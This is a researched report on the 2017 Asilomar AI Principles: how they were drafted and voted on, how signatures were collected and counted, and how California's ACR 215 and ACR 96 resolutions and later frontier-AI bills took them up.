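# Signatories and institutional uptake of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles

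## What the Asilomar AI Principles are and how they were agreed

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation, drew them up with the attendees of its January 2017 conference at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. FLI then published the principles on its website and invited anyone who agreed with them to sign. About 5,700 people have signed, including the heads of leading AI laboratories. The California legislature endorsed the principles in 2018. They have no legal force, so their influence depends on which people and institutions signed or endorsed them and what those signatories and endorsers did afterwards.

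### FLI and its two conferences

FLI was founded in 2014 by a group that included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, and AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna. Its stated purpose is to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from very large risks. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical essay on the principles, describes FLI as a promoter of longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to people in the distant future and therefore to preventing catastrophes now.

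FLI held its first AI conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. No journalists were present, and participants could not repeat anyone's statements without permission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the aim was to find research directions that would bring out the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. An open letter and a list of research priorities accompanied the meeting.

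The sequel, Beneficial AI 2017, was an invitation-only conference held from Thursday 5 to Sunday 8 January 2017. Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists sessions on the economics of automation on Friday, human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields) on Saturday, and law, policy and ethics on Sunday. Attendees included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, and Yann LeCun of Facebook, as well as the economist Jeffrey Sachs, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The blogger Scott Alexander's first-hand account, *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), also mentions the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and a United Nations chemical weapons inspector. Alexander noted that most attendees were American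 or European and lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers.

Sources disagree about how many people came. *Tech Leaders establish 23 Principles for ensuring Beneficial A.I*, from the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM), whose director attended, gives the number as 150. On Conn's page, the caption of a group photograph and a list of people missing from it together give 156 names and one unidentified person. Those names leave out Hassabis, who gave a talk, so the count is incomplete. Blue and Hogan report more than 1,000 participants, which fits neither source and is probably a mistake.

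Many of the attendees already had ties to FLI. In the two days before the conference, FLI ran a workshop for researchers it had funded, and the programme lists 25 people as grant-winning speakers. All 25 are also listed for the main conference, where they made up about a sixth of those present. The organisers had therefore selected the people who voted on the principles and funded some of them, though this doesn't mean that the grant winners voted as FLI wished.

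Scientists already knew Asilomar for a meeting in February 1975, where about 140 researchers, mostly molecular biologists, spent four days discussing recombinant DNA, made by splicing genetic material from one organism into that of another. Blue and Hogan recount that a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg had called in 1974 for a halt to such work until its hazards were better understood, and that researchers had complied. The meeting settled the conditions for resuming the work, chiefly physical and biological barriers to contain altered organisms. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned those conditions into guidelines for the research it funded.

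News reports immediately connected the principles to the 1975 biotechnology meeting, which GeekWire mentioned in its story. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) locates the legacy of 1975 less in any particular rule than in a way of working, in which scientists govern themselves and so keep the public's trust. Blue and Hogan argue that this precedent lets the people who build a technology decide which of its dangers count, without the public taking part. They also point out that when veterans of 1975 met again 25 years later, with philosophers, lawyers and officials, the group concluded that the old model no longer suited the times, partly because commercial interests had grown so strong in the field.

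There is a further difference between the two meetings, and it matters for everything that came after 2017. The biologists produced safeguards specific enough for a funding agency to write into its rules. The AI conference produced a page of aims. (A separate text now shares the name: Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, published principles from an April 2026 conference at the same site.)

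### The text

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) sorts the 23 principles into three groups. Principles 1 to 5, "Research Issues", cover the goal and funding of AI research, the link between researchers and policy-makers, and cooperation within the field. Principles 6 to 18, "Ethics and Values", cover the safety of AI systems, explanations when a system causes harm or takes part in a court's decision, privacy, the sharing of economic gains, human control and weapons. The last five, "Longer-term Issues", concern AI far more capable than the systems of 2017.

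Five of the principles bear most directly on the later conduct of AI companies and governments.

| Principle | Group | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5, Race Avoidance | Research issues | "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." |
| 18, AI Arms Race | Ethics and values | "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." |
| 21, Risks | Longer-term issues | Risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". |
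| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Longer-term issues | Systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could bring rapid growth "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". |
| 23, Common Good | Longer-term issues | Superintelligence "should only be developed in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit "all humanity rather than one state or organization". |

An existential risk is a danger to humanity's survival or its whole future. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems help build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn.

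Nineteen of the 23 principles use the verb "should". Three use "must": number 13, which forbids applying AI to personal data in ways that unreasonably restrict people's liberty, number 21, on catastrophic risks, and number 22, on self-improving systems. Principle 9 uses neither word and states that designers and builders have a stake in the moral consequences of their systems. The stronger verb in 21 and 22 suggests that the drafters took those two subjects more seriously than most of the list. Some principles refer to people in general terms. Principle 5 mentions teams that develop AI, principle 9 gives designers and builders "a responsibility and opportunity", and under principle 8 a competent human authority should be able to audit explanations in court cases. But the text does not name an organisation that must act, set a date, or appoint anyone to check whether signatories have complied.

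IIIM's own ethics policy is more specific than principle 18. The institute states that it will take on no project that is funded by military grants or aims to create AI-controlled weapons, and an outsider could tell if it broke that promise. Principle 18 calls only for avoiding an arms race, so a government or company could sincerely agree with it and still develop such weapons.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher of technology at California Polytechnic State University who attended the conference and signed the principles, discussed several of them in Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017). He supported them but found gaps in nearly all of them. He questioned the word "commensurate" in principle 21, because planners could match their effort to a disaster's probability, the damage it would do, or its expected impact, which is the probability multiplied by the damage. The wording points to expected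 impact, which Lin thought could mislead. If a risk threatens everyone on Earth but has a probability of 0.000001 per cent, the potential loss is so large that it may dominate the calculation and justify almost any expense. On principle 5, he said that cooperation would require a shared professional culture, which AI lacked because anyone who can write code may work in it without a licence or set training. He added that principle 23 presupposes a common set of ethical values, which people would first have to identify.

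Blue and Hogan make similar complaints about other principles. Principle 12 gives people rights over the data they generate but does not mention data that others collect about them, and principle 14 calls for AI to benefit as many people as possible without indicating how that might happen in an unequal world. Statements of principle are often vague in this way. This isn't always a fault, since a general text can outlast the technology of its time, but vagueness makes a breach very hard to prove.

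### How FLI and the attendees wrote it

Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers reviewed reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions on how society should manage the technology. They looked for overlaps, simplified where they could, and reduced the list to a first set of principles. Lin called the result something like a "meta-analysis" (a study that pools the findings of earlier studies) of the principles that Stanford University, the engineering association IEEE and the White House had recently published. He gave this consolidation as his reason for signing.

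Before the Asilomar conference, FLI sent attendees the draft in an extensive survey that asked for improvements and additions. It used the replies to produce what it describes as a significantly revised list, which attendees worked from at the conference. They split into small groups, which proposed some new principles, reworded existing ones and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on how far they supported each version, and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported.

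If everyone on Conn's list answered, a principle needed about 142 supporters and could pass with 15 people objecting. FLI's account gives the threshold but not the tallies or the proposals that failed, so we can't tell whether principle 22, for example, passed easily or barely. A rule this strict tends to favour wording that few people mind. Principle 19, which warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, shows how that can work. The computer scientist Dan Weld, one of the signatories whom FLI quotes, agreed with it because as a scientist he opposed unjustified assumptions of any kind. But it bothered him because he read into it a hint that superhuman AI was coming very soon, which he considered a distraction from nearer problems such as job losses.

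Alexander's notes describe the same process from one of the tables. Attendees had a lunch session to discuss the principles, perhaps change the wording, and decide which ones to support. He thought most of the principles were empty, and it amused him to watch "a bunch of geniuses debate generic platitudes". It reminded him of people in sensory deprivation tanks, who hallucinate for lack of stimulation. A Harvard professor moderated his table, explained the moral idea behind each suggestion, and led the group to answers that seemed obviously right in hindsight. Friends at other tables told him of reactions ranging from eye-rolling to real emotional investment, and his girlfriend reported that some tables nearly came to blows.

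Alexander was writing to entertain and saw only one table himself, but his report that the tables differed so much fits FLI's statement that the groups returned with rival versions. If people nearly fought over the wording, at least some of them thought it mattered. The public record doesn't show who argued for what, because the conference discouraged attendees from reporting one another's remarks.

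Alexander also thought the conference created common knowledge that everybody valued AI safety research (each person knew that the others knew it), whether or not everybody really did. The programme put an afternoon on superintelligence among sessions on more respectable subjects, so prominent researchers, including public sceptics, heard other prominent people call for such research and saw the audience applaud. His comment was about the event as a whole, but a published list of principles with a 90 per cent threshold could work in much the same way.

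### Publication and later descriptions

FLI published the principles at the end of January 2017, although its web page for them is dated 11 August 2017. Cuthbertson (2017) reported in *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warn of artificial intelligence arms race*, a Newsweek article of Tuesday 31 January, that FLI had published them the day before. Also on 31 January, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University, whose three co-founders had all spoken at the conference, announced that more than 1,500 people had already signed (CSER, 2017). The August date may belong to a later version of the page.

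FLI's article about the drafting is dated 18 January 2017, but it says that the principles "have since become" highly influential, which nobody could have written in the month of the conference. FLI, which organised the conference, evidently revised the article later, and it is the only complete account of the drafting.

The organisers' ambitions were fairly modest at the time. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), sent on 2 February, they hoped that the principles would supply "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". FLI now calls them "one of the earliest and most influential sets of AI governance principles". Another FLI page, *Asilomar AI Principles*, describes them as "widely-endorsed" and says that people broadly recognise them as formative for many later efforts in AI ethics and governance. "One of the earliest" is fair, given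 that Lin could already name three predecessors. Blue and Hogan, who are not trying to promote FLI, agree that the principles were influential and helped to set the agenda for later frameworks.

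## How signatures were collected and counted, and who signed

Attendees at Asilomar voted on each principle separately, while signatories endorsed all 23 at once through a single form under the full text on FLI's website. Because the votes were separate, the results don't show how many attendees supported the full list. Under the 90 per cent threshold, up to a tenth of attendees may have opposed any one principle. Across 23 principles, those objections could have been spread so that every attendee opposed at least one, but if the same tenth objected each time, the other nine-tenths supported the full list.

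Most signatories had no part in the drafting. Even if all of the roughly 157 people on Conn's list of attendees had signed, they would make up less than 3 per cent of the final total.

### The form and the checks

The signature form was open to the public from the start. In its newsletter of 2 February 2017, the Future of Life Institute encouraged readers to join the "researchers and concerned citizens" who had already signed. The form is still on the web page for the principles, along with an email address for people who think their signature was added by mistake.

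According to its lists of signatories, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) now checks every signature before publishing it, using email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of its "data vetting team". FLI also marks a name as "verified" when its staff have confirmed the signature directly with the person, or when the person has declared it publicly online.

Email verification shows that somebody controls an address, but a prankster could still enter another person's name. Filters remove repeated entries, though they may miss a person who signs twice from different addresses. A reviewer can remove obvious jokes. Only direct contact or a public declaration firmly ties the name to the person, so an unmarked signature is weaker evidence than a marked one.

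It is unclear how much of this system existed in 2017. FLI uses the same explanation on the signatory list for its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), first released in 2015, which called for a ban on some autonomous weapons. The wording is evidently standard across the website and does not include the date any check was introduced. On the letter's main page, FLI states that it supports "signature verification and list management" and directs administrative questions to Max Tegmark. This suggests that FLI checked signatures before Asilomar, but the page does not describe how.

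Records from 2017 document an open online invitation to sign the principles and a growing list of names. Email verification, filters, staff review and the "verified" mark are documented only for FLI's current system.

Names also arrived quickly. GeekWire reported more than 800 signatories at the launch, and the count had nearly doubled by CSER's announcement on 31 January. Some of the first signatories were presumably attendees who had known the principles for weeks, but FLI was still adding hundreds of names within a day or two, which left little time to examine each one.

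This matters little for the best-known signatories. Newspapers printed their names, and FLI published interviews with several of them, so a false signature would probably have been noticed. The total is less certain, but even if one name in twenty were false, more than 5,400 genuine signatures would remain.

### The counts from 2017 onwards

*Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018), written for the Federation of German Scientists, reports that more than 1,000 researchers and almost 2,000 other people signed within the first six weeks. That period ended in mid-March 2017 if counted from publication. The paper's numbers need some caution because it also puts attendance at the conference at almost 1,000, which is far too high, but its signature count fits the counts before and after it.

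FLI's page gives two different totals. The counter at the top shows 5,720, while an undated sentence further down gives 1,200 "AI/Robotics researchers" and 2,342 "others", or 3,542 people, which is 2,178 fewer. The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), a resolution endorsing the principles, gives a figure of more than 1,200 researchers "as of March 2018", so FLI probably wrote the sentence around then and never updated it.

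When California adopted that resolution, the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) named eleven signatories and mentioned more than 3,800 others. The next count by group appears in a second California resolution, introduced in June 2023 and reproduced by the news organisation CalMatters in *ACR 96* (2023). It lists 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others. The total of 5,720 matches the number on the institute's counter.

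| Date | Signatures | Share of 5,720 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of January 2017 | More than 800 | 14% | GeekWire |
| 31 January 2017 | More than 1,500 | 26% | CSER |
| First six weeks | About 3,000 (over 1,000 researchers, almost 2,000 others) | 52% | Bartosch and colleagues |
| About March 2018 | 3,542 (1,200 researchers, 2,342 others) | 62% | Future of Life Institute |
| 31 August 2018 | More than 3,800 | 67% | Future of Life Institute |
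| June 2023 | 5,720 (1,797 researchers, 3,923 others) | 100% | CalMatters |
| After 22 September 2025 | 5,720 | 100% | Future of Life Institute |

About half of all signatories signed in the first six weeks, and two thirds had signed by the end of August 2018. Most responded to the launch or its immediate aftermath, when the most capable AI systems were far weaker than those of the 2020s. The total also counts everyone who has ever signed, so it can't show how many would sign now. In August 2018, FLI still counted Stephen Hawking, who had died several months earlier.

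Researchers made up 34 per cent of the list in about March 2018 and 31 per cent in June 2023. Of the 2,178 people who joined between those two counts, 597 (27 per cent) were researchers, and FLI placed the rest in its other group.

The total has not changed since at least June 2023. *FLI Open Letters*, the Future of Life Institute's index of its letters, lists 5,720 signatures for the principles, and its newest item dates from February 2024. FLI's main page showed the same number after September 2025. I think it is more likely that FLI stopped updating the list than that nobody signed in that time.

 

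The earlier pace of signing supports this explanation. After the first six weeks, the list gained roughly 45 names a month until March 2018, and about 33 a month on average between August 2018 and June 2023. At the lower rate, around 900 more people would have signed by September 2025. The counters for two of FLI's other letters, from 2023 and 2024, also did not change between the index and the later page, which suggests a common cause in how FLI runs its website. However, the list may have reached 5,720 well before June 2023, and the average would not show that earlier stop. Either way, the unchanged total is poor evidence that support for the principles has ended.

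The principles' 5,720 signatures are about half the 11,251 that the same index shows for FLI's 2015 letter on research priorities, and about a sixth of the 34,378 it shows for the autonomous weapons letter. Having to agree with 23 principles, rather than a single demand for a ban on certain weapons, may have put some people off.

### Who signed

The eleven signatories FLI named in August 2018 illustrate the list's range. Four worked on AI at large companies: Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean and Ray Kurzweil of Google, and Tom Gruber of Apple. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were leading academic researchers. The other five were Hawking, Elon Musk, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Anthony Romero, head of the American Civil Liberties Union.

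Some of the most famous signatories already had close ties to FLI. Bartosch and colleagues list Hawking, Musk and Russell among its founders and strong supporters. Musk had also paid for a $10 million FLI research programme in 2015, which funded 37 projects. Their signatures brought the principles publicity but are weak evidence that the text persuaded people outside FLI's circle.

Other signatories worked for a wider range of employers. GeekWire named Ryan Calo of the University of Washington and Ho John Lee of Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute's article on the drafting quoted nine signatories, including Guruduth Banavar, a vice-president at IBM Research, and his colleague Francesca Rossi. Six of the nine held posts at universities in the United States, Canada or Australia: Bengio, Anca Dragan, Toby Walsh, Stefano Ermon, Dan Weld and Roman Yampolskiy. The ninth, Kay Firth-Butterfield,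 ran the organisation AI-Austin and taught law. The institute chose the nine to start a discussion, so they aren't a representative sample.

Later summaries of the list also name Yann LeCun of Facebook, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, the Dutch politician Kees Verhoeven and the philosopher William MacAskill. Bartosch and colleagues thought the supporters included many key players from Western industrialised countries. FLI offers the text in Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Russian, but it gives no breakdown of signatories by country, so the Western share is unknown.

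Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who both went on to run leading AI companies, attended the conference, and the programme published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists Amodei on a panel about superintelligence. Attendees and speakers were not required to sign the principles. Later summaries count Amodei as a signatory, though FLI did not include him in its 2018 selection of prominent names. Altman appears in neither those summaries nor FLI's selection, and his attendance alone does not establish that he signed.

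A missing name does not show that someone refused to sign. The person may have disagreed with the text, disliked open letters in general or never seen the form, and FLI publishes no list of people who declined.

### Company staff and companies

There is no documented case of a company signing the principles as a company. In 2018 FLI attributed the endorsements to "AI research leaders at" Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI. That wording is accurate, but readers could easily misread it as an endorsement by the five organisations themselves.

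Hassabis's signature expressed his own view but did not commit DeepMind's board or its parent company to any policy. If he had left, the company would have had no promise to keep or withdraw. A research leader's signature does show that someone with influence inside the company agreed with the text, which may have some influence when colleagues argue over a decision.

In the year it published the principles, FLI also tried wording an open letter in the voice of companies. Its index includes an August 2017 letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The letter begins "As companies building the technologies in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics". The principles have no comparable opening and no request that signatories speak for their employers.

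### How the labels grew

FLI divides signatories into "AI/Robotics researchers" and "others". Its page does not explain how it decides who counts as a researcher, and it has used the word loosely elsewhere. Its article on the drafting introduced all nine of the people it quoted, including Firth-Butterfield, as AI researchers. In August 2018 it followed its eleven prominent names with "more than 3,800 other AI researchers and experts". Read literally, that wording includes Gordon-Levitt and every member of the public who had filled in the form.

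California's legislators used grander terms, as the recitals of their two resolutions show. (Recitals are the statements of fact that come before the decision itself.)

| Document | Researchers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, about March 2018 | 1,200 "AI/Robotics researchers" | 2,342 "others" |
| California Legislature, 2018 resolution | More than 1,200 "of the world's leading AI researchers" | "leaders in government, industry, and academia", without a number |
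| CalMatters, text of the 2023 resolution | 1,797 "AI and robotics researchers" | 3,923 "leaders in government, industry, and academia" |
| CalMatters, committee analysis of July 2023 | Almost 1,800 "of the world's leading AI researchers" | Almost 4,000 "leaders in government, industry, and academia" |

The 2018 resolution exaggerated the standing of the researchers who signed. Legislators described them all as leading researchers, although FLI had counted researchers of any rank. The legislators' claim that leaders from government, industry and academia had also signed was easier to defend, since it was true as long as some such people had.

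In 2023 the drafters corrected the first label by dropping "the world's leading" and restoring the word "robotics". But they made the second label inaccurate by applying the old phrase about leaders to all 3,923 people in FLI's count of others, although FLI had invited any concerned citizen to sign. Most likely, somebody put new figures into the 2018 sentence without checking what the figures measured.

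Staff of the California State Assembly committee that examined the 2023 resolution then combined the two exaggerations. In an analysis meant to summarise the measure, they restored the phrase "the world's leading AI researchers", which the new text no longer contained. They also wrote in the opening synopsis that the principles had been endorsed by "world leaders in government, industry, and academia", although most readers understand "world leaders" to mean presidents and prime ministers.

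Bartosch and colleagues described the first group as scientists directly involved in AI research and development, and the second only as other individuals. Some of those individuals, such as Musk and Romero, led large organisations, but FLI's figures don't show how many others did. A legislator who relied on the committee's analysis would have mistaken a public sign-up list for a list of nearly 4,000 leaders.

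## The California resolutions of 2018 and 2023

In 2018, both houses of the California legislature adopted Assembly Concurrent Resolution (ACR) 215, which endorsed all 23 Asilomar AI Principles. In 2023, the Assembly adopted ACR 96, which had almost the same text with newer, higher signature counts, but the Senate never voted on it.

A concurrent resolution states a view shared by both houses of the Legislature, the Assembly and the Senate. When both houses pass a bill, the governor can sign or veto it, and if it becomes law it can create duties, penalties and public agencies. A concurrent resolution is filed with the Secretary of State without going to the governor, and it creates no legal duty. ACR 215 therefore doesn't legally bind AI companies in California or the legislators who voted for it.

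### What the Legislature adopted in 2018

The California Legislature's resolution *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) ends with two operative clauses. In the first, the Legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as "guiding values" both for developing AI and for making public policy about it. The second contains the resolution's only requirement, which is that the Chief Clerk of the Assembly send copies to the resolution's author for distribution.

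The mention of public policy had the most potential because it concerned the legislators' own future work. But they didn't assign any committee or state agency to compare later bills with the principles. The Legislature's lawyers marked the measure as not needing fiscal committee review. The recitals reproduce all 23 principles, so the endorsement also covered self-improving systems and superintelligence, which were unusual subjects for a state legislature in 2018.

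Kevin Kiley, a Republican Assembly member, introduced the resolution in April 2018, and it was complete five months later. The dates and votes below come from *CA ACR215* (2018), a page on the bill-tracking service LegiScan, and the hearing lengths come from CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018).

| Date in 2018 | Stage | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April | Introduction by Kiley | | |
| 19 June | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | 10–0 | 20 minutes |
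| 25 June | Assembly floor | Adopted, no tally | 6 minutes |
| 14 August | Senate Judiciary Committee | 5–0, two not voting | 31 minutes |
| 30 August | Senate floor | 39–0, one not voting | 5 minutes |
| 7 September | Filing with the Secretary of State | Resolution Chapter 206 | |

LegiScan has roll calls for three of the four votes. The missing one is the Assembly floor vote, which was probably taken by voice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) later stated that nobody in either house had voted no. No tally confirms this for the Assembly floor, but the list of sponsors makes it easy to believe.

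The 2018 resolution had 73 sponsors, of whom 51 were Democrats and 22 were Republicans. LegiScan counts 52 Democrats, 20 Republicans and one independent because it uses later party labels. Brian Maienschein, now listed as a Democrat, and Chad Mayes, now listed as an independent, were both Republicans when the Assembly voted. LegiScan also lists five sponsors as senators because they later changed chambers. All 73 sat in the Assembly at the time, so more than nine in ten of its members sponsored the resolution. The Assembly revised the list of co-authors on the day of the floor vote, so some of them may have joined only then.

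No roll call contains a vote against the resolution. Two members of the Senate Judiciary Committee and one senator on the floor did not vote, possibly just because they were out of the room. The four discussions total 62 minutes, and Open States' *ACR 215* (2018), another tracking page, has the text but no committee analysis. There is no documented objection, although a member could have raised a doubt aloud and still voted yes. Kiley also had the advantage of sitting on the committee that approved the resolution in June. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2018) lists him among the ten members who voted for it, with seven Democrats and two other Republicans.

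### What Kiley and FLI wanted from it

In *Kiley*, an article for the government-technology news service Techwire, Nick-Kearney reported the reasons that Kiley, the resolution's author, gave for it. Kiley expected advances in AI to "shake the foundations of just about every policy area", and in his experience legislators had considered the subject only narrowly. He read the principles as a call for dialogue with legislators, presumably because principle 3 asks for a healthy exchange between researchers and policy-makers, and he used the resolution "as a way to begin that dialogue". He also mentioned that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles, as had Musk and Hawking. This is direct evidence that the signatures had some political use, at least in introducing the principles to people who had never heard of them.

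The dialogue had begun without the principles. The Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, held a public hearing on AI in January 2018. On 6 March, a month before Kiley introduced ACR 215, the Assembly privacy committee held another with a select committee on emerging technologies. The agenda for that hearing (2018) lists Kiley as the privacy committee's vice-chair. The committee's background paper, *Identifying the Promises and Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), raised questions about which jobs and social groups AI would harm most, whether existing common law could handle the legal problems, and how the state could protect people without hindering innovation. It did not mention the principles, and its questions were harder than anything in the resolution legislators later voted on.

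The Future of Life Institute (FLI) backed the measure early, as did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. After the Senate voted, FLI announced that the State of California had unanimously adopted "legislation" in support of the principles. This overstated the result, since the governor had no part in the decision and the resolution changed no law. Later in the announcement, FLI acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". It valued the vote as a show of support across sectors, and its AI policy lead, Jessica Cussins, hoped that other governments would follow.

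In the same announcement, Kiley also argued that endorsing the principles would help reinforce California's "competitive edge" in AI. Few groups have reason to oppose a measure that might improve an industry's reputation and imposes no obligations on it, which partly explains the votes.

Kiley tried to go further in 2019, when he introduced Assembly Bill (AB) 459 and described ACR 215 as "only the first step". According to the Assembly privacy committee's *State government* (2019), the bill would have given a planned state commission on AI until November 2020 to recommend minimum standards for the use of AI by state agencies. The standards had to cover human responsibility for the effects of AI tools, appeals against decisions made with them, security, privacy, and monitoring for bias and job losses. Committee staff noticed that FLI had suggested nearly the same list in a letter supporting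 AB 976, the separate bill to create the commission. They also traced the topics to a November 2018 report by the Little Hoover Commission.

AB 459 is the closest documented link between the resolution and a proposed rule, because Kiley connected the two himself. But the bill was several steps away from binding anyone. It could take effect only if AB 976 did, and the commission would only recommend standards for later legislation. Those standards would apply to state agencies as users of AI, not to AI developers.

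### The second resolution

Josh Hoover, another Republican in the Assembly, introduced ACR 96 on 12 June 2023, about two weeks after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He changed almost nothing in the 2018 text except the signature counts. The recitals still listed recent advances such as speech recognition and "learning games from scratch", and did not mention the chatbots that had put AI in the news that year.

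Staff of the Assembly privacy committee called the new text "virtually identical" to the old one and judged the principles to be as relevant as they had been in 2017. Neither FLI, which had celebrated the first resolution as historic, nor any other organisation had registered support or opposition by the hearing on 11 July.

The staff's account of the principles doesn't always match the text. They wrote that the measure did not specifically address the existential threat described in the statement of May 2023, although principle 21, which their own analysis reproduces, names "catastrophic or existential risks". They also credited the principles with encouraging the use of AI for the benefit of the environment, which none of the 23 mentions. Hoover praised the inclusion of fairness, but it appears only in a question under principle 2 about making legal systems "more fair and efficient". He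 added that the measure "ensures" responsible use of AI, which no resolution can do. These errors do no damage because the resolution has no legal force, which may be why nobody caught them. Lawyers for the affected companies would have checked a bill line by line.

The committee approved ACR 96 by 10–0 and sent it to the consent calendar, a list of uncontested measures that members pass together without debate. CalMatters records that the Assembly adopted it on 14 August 2023 by 74–0. Open States lists 70 sponsors, nearly as many as in 2018. The last entry in the resolution's history is its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 23 August. It lapsed when the two-year session ended, and CalMatters gives its status as "Failed". The record doesn't show why the committee, which had approved ACR 215, let ACR 96 expire. Perhaps nobody thought a second endorsement was worth the time because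 the first was still on file.

At least one database of AI laws and policies has the outcome wrong. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) lists the resolution as enacted on 30 November 2024. Neither CalMatters nor Open States, which draws on the Legislature's own website, shows a Senate vote, and a concurrent resolution can't pass without one. 30 November 2024 was the last day of the session, so the entry probably gives the date the measure died as the date it was enacted. Anyone who counts government endorsements from the database would credit California with two instead of one.

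### A resolution written by a chatbot

Another measure from 2023 illustrates how little effort a resolution can take. Senate Concurrent Resolution (SCR) 17, by Senator Bill Dodd, supported the five principles in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House had published in October 2022. According to the Assembly privacy committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), Dodd's office produced the text in January 2023 by giving ChatGPT a one-sentence request and the White House's web page on the *Blueprint*. The Senate passed the resolution 33–0. One local political club wrote in support, and nobody registered opposition. The law firm Akin, in *California Legislature Adopts Country's First AI-drafted Resolution* (2023), dated the final adoption to 14 August, the same day the Assembly approved ACR 96.

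For comparison, committee staff asked newer chatbots to write the resolution again and printed the results. Google's Bard replaced the *Blueprint*'s five principles with five of its own: human-centred design, transparency, accountability, fairness and safety. It left out data privacy and the right to a human alternative, which are both in the *Blueprint*. Bard's version still looks like a normal resolution, and a legislator who hadn't read the *Blueprint* could have voted for it without noticing the change.

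SCR 17 went further than ACR 215 by committing the Legislature to "examining and implementing" the White House principles in its own legislation, where the 2018 resolution had only expressed support. The stronger wording didn't lose the resolution any votes. Two bills from the same year would have put similar ideas into practice. AB 331 would have drawn on the *Blueprint* to regulate automated decision tools, and Senate Bill (SB) 313, also by Dodd, would have set up a state Office of Artificial Intelligence. By June 2023, however, the appropriations committees, which examine what bills cost, had held both back.

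A resolution that takes little effort can still be sincere. Dodd and Kiley evidently cared about the subject, since both also wrote bills on it. But if a legislator's office can produce the text in an afternoon and no one has a reason to object, a unanimous vote is a poor measure of how many members would make sacrifices for the same ideas.

### The bills that would have bound companies

If the principles had become guiding values for public policy, California's later bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, should reflect them. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first of these bills, SB 1047, in 2024. The March version covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than anyone was believed to have used by then. It required developers to determine, before training such a model, whether they could rule out certain dangerous capabilities,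 such as helping someone make a weapon capable of mass casualties. Developers that could not rule them out needed safeguards, including a way to shut the model down completely. The state could seek penalties of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, opens its discussion of frameworks for responsible AI with the Asilomar conference and ACR 215. Staff called the principles "aspirational rather than prescriptive" and summarised them in three bullet points, with the part about catastrophic or existential risks in emphasised type. They listed ACR 215 again at the end, under earlier legislation.

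Staff did not connect any provision of the bill with a particular principle. The computing threshold matched one in President Biden's executive order on AI. Developers would look to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a proposed state division and industry practice for detailed safety guidance. When the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed the dangers as imagined, staff replied with the 2023 statement on extinction and supportive comments from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They cited voluntary safety commitments that seven companies had made at the White House in 2023 to show that the duties were reasonable. The principles would have been weak support for either point because they contain no estimate of the danger and no specific practice that a company had agreed to follow.

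Parts of Wiener's bill resemble the Asilomar principles. Its requirement that a model can be shut down fits principle 16, on human control, and its duty to prevent mass casualties fits principle 21. But these ideas were common by 2024, so the similarity alone doesn't establish where Wiener found them.

Public bodies can take up a text at four levels: mentioning it, using it as a source, endorsing it, or making it a binding rule. The California Legislature endorsed the principles in ACR 215. Six years later, a legislative committee's analysis of SB 1047 did little more than mention them.

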